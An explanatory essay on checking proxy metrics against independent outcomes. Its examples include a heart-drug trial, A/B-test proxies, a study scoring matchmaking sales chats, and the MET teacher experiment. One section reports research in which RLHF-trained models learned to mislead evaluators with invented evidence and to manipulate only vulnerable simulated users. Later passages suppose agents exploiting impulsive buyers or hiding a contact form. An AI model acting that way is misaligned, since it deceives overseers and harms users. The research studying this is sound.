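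The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the best-known case of a surrogate that misled doctors. People who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppressed those beats, in the hope of preventing deaths. The trial's researchers first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomised only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients taking the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate despite improving a surrogate that correlated with death.

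### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

A single trial can show that a surrogate fails for one treatment, but researchers need many trials to show that it usually works. Large technology companies have many trials. They call the outcome they care about most the north star metric. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) observes that many experiments don't change this metric significantly, partly because it isn't sensitive enough. Companies therefore look for a more sensitive proxy and use past experiments to check whether changes that raised the proxy also raised the north star.

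The obvious method is to correlate the two effects across experiments, but this can create agreement from nothing. Each experiment only estimates its effects, and it estimates both from the same users. If the new version happens to get more enthusiastic users, both metrics rise. With $s$ and $t$ for the true effects on the proxy and the north star, and $e_s$ and $e_t$ for the errors in estimating them,

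$$\operatorname{cov}(\hat s, \hat t) = \operatorname{cov}(s,t) + \operatorname{cov}(e_s, e_t).$$

Suppose the true effects on the proxy and the north star are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, while the errors in estimating them each have a variance of 3 and correlate at 0.6. The estimated effects will then correlate at 1.8/4 = 0.45. A company can remove this spurious correlation by randomly splitting each experiment's users in half, then estimating the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on the north star from the other.

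*Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* also uses past experiments to estimate how often each metric leads to a wrong conclusion. A metric can show a difference that doesn't exist (a type I error), miss a real one (type II) or point in the wrong direction (type III). A type III error is especially harmful because the company would launch the worse version.

Developers can also use past experiments to choose weights. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) presents a method for building a composite proxy from simpler metrics this way. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes similar work at Netflix. Researchers there built a new proxy as a weighted sum, then used 123 past A/B tests to estimate the total gain in the north star metric under different rules for launching changes. The new proxy did better than the old one, so Netflix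 adopted it and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

A company that launches the versions with the best estimated gains and then adds up those same estimates will count luck as improvement. It can avoid this by choosing versions using some users and measuring the gain on others. Small companies also have too few experiments to fit a score reliably, since each experiment supplies only one data point. With ten past experiments and three useless components, regression would by chance produce a correlation of about 0.58 between the fitted score and the outcome.

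Companies can combine the proxy with the north star, and *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) shows that the best mixture depends on the size of the experiment. A simple version of the calculation shows why. Let $v$ be the variance in true effects on the north star that the proxy can't predict, and $u$ the sampling variance of the measured effect on the north star. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the best weight on the north star is $v/(v+u)$. Suppose $v$ is 1, and $u$ is 9 with 10,000 users. The weight is then 10 percent with 10,000 users, 53 percent with 100,000 and 92 percent with a million, because adding users reduces $u$ but not $v$.

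A proxy chosen this way is reliable only for changes like those in the past experiments. Netflix's researchers selected their 123 tests to resemble the ones they expected to run, such as changes to recommendations. Training a chatbot directly on the proxy would be a different kind of change, so the past experiments would provide little evidence about it.

### Sales conversations and purchases

Chen and colleagues compared a composite score with purchases on a Chinese matchmaking platform, where sales agents talk to parents seeking partners for their adult children. The service costs from ¥469 for a month to ¥1,688 for a year. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions.

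In a pilot with 14 conversations, those that didn't lead to a sale scored higher on average than those that did (2.70 versus 2.48). All three sales came from human agents, although an AI agent handled ten of the conversations. The AI agent scored well on remembering earlier messages and poorly on pacing (when to press ahead and when to wait). The comparison therefore confounded conversation quality with agent type.

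For the main study, Chen and colleagues sampled 25 conversations that led to a verified payment and 35 that did not, all with human agents. The table shows the Spearman correlations with payment.

| Dimension | Weight in the composite | Correlation with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 20% | 0.368 |
| Pacing | 20% | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 20% | 0.178 |
| Product accuracy | 10% | 0.156 |
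| Handling objections | 15% | 0.143 |
| Consistency with the brand | 5% | 0.138 |
| Memory of the conversation | 10% | 0.018 |
| Composite score | | 0.272 |

Only two dimensions, finding out needs and pacing, were significant after a correction for testing seven. Pacing still predicted payment after Chen and colleagues allowed for conversation length. They conclude that weak dimensions such as memory dilute the composite, which is plausible, but they didn't test whether the composite did worse than its best component. The 95 percent intervals are about 0.13 to 0.57 for finding out needs, 0.02 to 0.49 for the composite and −0.24 to 0.27 for memory.

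Chen and colleagues call this composite equally weighted, although its weights range from 5 to 20 percent. Truly equal weights gave a correlation of 0.230. After the pilot, they designed another set of weights, with 40 percent on pacing and nothing on memory. These gave a correlation of 0.607 on the pilot conversations. On the 60 new conversations, they gave 0.351, compared with 0.291 for the original weights. The figure of 0.272 differs because missing scores were treated differently.

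The 0.351 is therefore less circular than it first appears. The new weighting halved the weight on finding out needs, the best predictor in the 60 conversations, which nobody fitting weights to those conversations would have done. Some selection remains, because Chen and colleagues compared six sets of weights on the same conversations and emphasise the best one.

A fall from 0.607 to 0.351 is unsurprising for weights chosen on 14 conversations, but the outcomes also differed. The pilot had no payment records and instead used Claude's ratings of how far the parent's trust had developed, so its outcome was not independent of raters.

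Chen and colleagues also ran a cross-validation within the main study. Four times, they refitted the weights on 45 conversations and tested them on the other 15. The refitted weights had an average correlation of 0.294, compared with 0.179 for equal weights. But the four correlations had a standard deviation of 0.39, so each average is uncertain by about 0.2. The refitted weights did better in three of the four tests, but if either set of weights were equally likely to do better in each test, a result at least that good would occur 31 percent of the time.

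If the platform refits the weights to purchases, testing them on those same purchases would be circular. A purchase also depends partly on chance, such as whether the parent had just been paid, and the refitted weights can reflect that chance. The platform would need later purchases to test them.

Another weakness is that Claude read the parents' replies as well as the agent's messages. A parent who is already eager to buy will answer questions and accept suggestions, which makes the agent's pacing look good. The correlation may therefore come from the parents' intentions rather than the agent's skill. Chen and colleagues suggest scoring only the early part of each conversation, or assigning sales strategies at random.

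The study hasn't shown that raising the score would raise sales, or that the correlations hold for AI agents. The AI agent's pacing score rose from 1.60 in the pilot to 2.70 after two rounds of changes to its prompt, but the study didn't include a randomised comparison to test whether the agent sold more after the changes.

### A composite score tested by assigning classes at random

The Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, funded by the Gates Foundation, ran a randomised test of a composite score. In *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?*, Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013) combined three measures of teachers from the 2009–10 school year: value-added (how far students' test results exceeded what their earlier results and backgrounds predicted), trained observers' ratings of four lesson videos, and student surveys. They weighted the measures to best predict the same teachers'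 value-added in 2008–09, and kept the 2010–11 results to test the composite.

Kane and colleagues had schools draw up class lists for 2010–11, then randomly assigned the lists among teachers of the same grade and subject in each school. Without random assignment, teachers who always get students who improve quickly for reasons unrelated to the teaching would have both high composite scores and high later results. Agreement between the two would then not be enough to validate the scores.

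Many students ended up with a different teacher anyway. Between 27 and 66 percent stayed with the assigned teacher, depending on the district. Comparing students by their actual teachers would have brought back the original problem, so Kane and colleagues used the random assignment to estimate the effect indirectly:

$$\text{effect of the actual teacher's score} = \frac{\text{effect of the assigned teacher's score on test results}}{\text{effect of the assigned teacher's score on the actual teacher's score}}.$$

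The denominator was 0.293, meaning that if one class's assigned teacher had a composite score 0.100 higher than another's, its students' actual teachers scored only 0.029 higher on average. If those students' test results were 0.028 higher, the ratio would be about 0.96. A ratio of 1 would mean that the composite predicted differences of the right size on average. The published estimate, which allows for differences in compliance between schools, was 0.955, with a 95 percent interval from 0.714 to 1.196.

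The evidence was stronger for mathematics, where the estimate was 1.039, than for English, where it was 0.697 with an interval from 0.280 to 1.114. Scores can also be accurate on average and still be far off for individual teachers. Kane and colleagues found that some teachers with scores in the bottom tenth produced larger gains than teachers with higher scores.

The experiment supports the test-based part of the composite more than its ratings, because value-added had by far the largest weight. In primary school mathematics, student surveys accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in teachers' value-added in another year, and lesson observations for about 2 percent, even with teachers' experience and qualifications included in the regression. The experiment mostly shows that teachers whose past students made larger test gains also cause larger gains in later students.

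Rothstein and Mathis (2013), in *Review of Two Culminating Reports from the MET Project*, call the experiment unprecedented in scale but doubt that it settles the question of bias. Teachers with unusual classes, such as those who take all of a school's Spanish speakers, are the most likely to get unfair scores. They were underrepresented in the experiment, and their students may have been the least likely to stay where the researchers assigned them. This is a serious gap because the estimate applies only to classes that followed the assignment. Kane and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't test comparisons between schools.

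Rothstein and Mathis also object to treating test gains as the standard. Each of the three measures was the best predictor of itself in another year, and value-added rankings of teachers correlated at only about 0.4 with rankings based on observations. Somebody therefore has to decide which result matters before the data can be used to determine the right weights. *Forming Composite Measures of Effective Teaching* makes the same distinction between value weights, which policymakers use to define what they care about, and empirical weights, which best predict it.

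Results on other outcomes support this objection. On harder tests that required writing and analysis, a predicted gain of one unit corresponded to an actual gain of 0.66 units, according to a summary by the research network J-PAL. *Teacher Effects on Complex Cognitive Skills and Social-Emotional Competencies* (Kraft, 2019) used the same random assignment to study open-ended tasks, perseverance and effort in class. Teachers had large effects on these outcomes, but the usual evaluation measures were only weakly related to those effects.

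### Training that raised approval but not correctness

An independent outcome can also show whether training a model on human judgments has improved it or only made it more persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. To train the question-answering model, they used a reward model trained either on Chatbot Arena preferences or on people's judgments of similar answers.

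Wen and colleagues then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without revealing which were which. Evaluators had three minutes to choose between two possible answers to a question, or ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The researchers checked the programs with an average of 34 software tests each. For the questions, they used an answer key from people who had worked without a time limit. This key depended on human judgment but not on anyone's opinion of the model's argument.

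| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for.

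The programming experiment also shows that agreement with raters does not guarantee a good measure of correctness. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with human judgments at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between one person's judgments and another's. Actual correctness correlated with human judgments at only 0.49, so a developer choosing a reward by its agreement with people would have picked the two simple tests over the full set.

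The evaluators had little time, and today's models are far more capable, so the size of these effects may not carry over. Later in 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues found a related problem when they trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were easy to manipulate, models could learn to identify them and manipulate only them. A developer who checked average behaviour could easily miss this. Since language models played the users, the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it happens with real people.

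### Perceived and measured speed

People can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. In early 2025 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the developers expected AI to speed them up by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had sped them up by 20 percent. Their tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. A productivity score fitted to their opinions would have indicated a speedup when the tools had slowed them down.

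The 19 percent estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent, and it applies to tools from early 2025. METR (2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took 4 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

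METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Even when a trial measures an objective outcome, people's choices about whether to take part and which tasks to submit can still bias the results. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure. METR thinks developers are probably faster with AI than they were in early 2025, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much faster.

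In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed. Value and speed are different quantities, so the estimates don't contradict the trials, but the trials are a good reason to treat the estimates with caution.

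Even an objective measure of activity can overstate the benefit. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study that found developers with AI tools can write much more code than those without, but their releases of new software don't keep pace. A composite score that counted code written would therefore show a larger improvement than one that counted software released.

### Slow, noisy and narrow outcomes

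Independent outcomes can be expensive and slow to collect. The MET project took three years, $45 million and 3,000 volunteer teachers, according to CommonWealth Beacon. A developer who tests several chatbot versions a week can't wait that long, so they will use a proxy for most decisions and occasionally check it against the outcome.

Outcomes are also noisy. If the old chatbot solves 60 percent of problems and the new one solves 63 percent, a company needs about 4,100 customers for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting changes in rare outcomes requires far more data. Only about 0.5 percent of the matchmaking platform's conversations led to a verified payment. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 0.6 percent, the platform would need about 86,000 conversations for each version, but its logs for March to July 2025 contained only 59,316 in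 total. A low correlation with individual purchases also doesn't prove that a score is poor. Whether a parent pays depends on money, family and timing as well as the agent's skill, so even a perfect measure of that skill would predict individual purchases badly.

An outcome can also be too narrow. A program may pass every test and still be impossible to maintain, and an arithmetic test doesn't measure whether students have learned to persevere. The problem gets worse when developers train on the outcome, because the outcome then becomes another proxy. A chatbot rewarded for preventing repeat contacts could learn to hide the contact form. Rothstein and Mathis note a similar warning in the MET report that high stakes could make test scores less accurate as teachers taught to the test.

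A purchase benefits the seller but may not benefit the buyer, which is the strongest reason for caution about the sales study. Chen and colleagues found that some buyers were elderly parents who made impulsive purchases late at night. Of the successful conversations they examined, half showed trust breaking down after the purchase and 43 percent mentioned a refund. An agent trained to increase purchases could learn to find more parents like these. Chen and colleagues propose also tracking refunds, satisfaction and referrals, which would catch some harmful sales, though satisfaction is another rating. None of these measures shows whether the parents' son or daughter found a partner, which is what the parents paid for.
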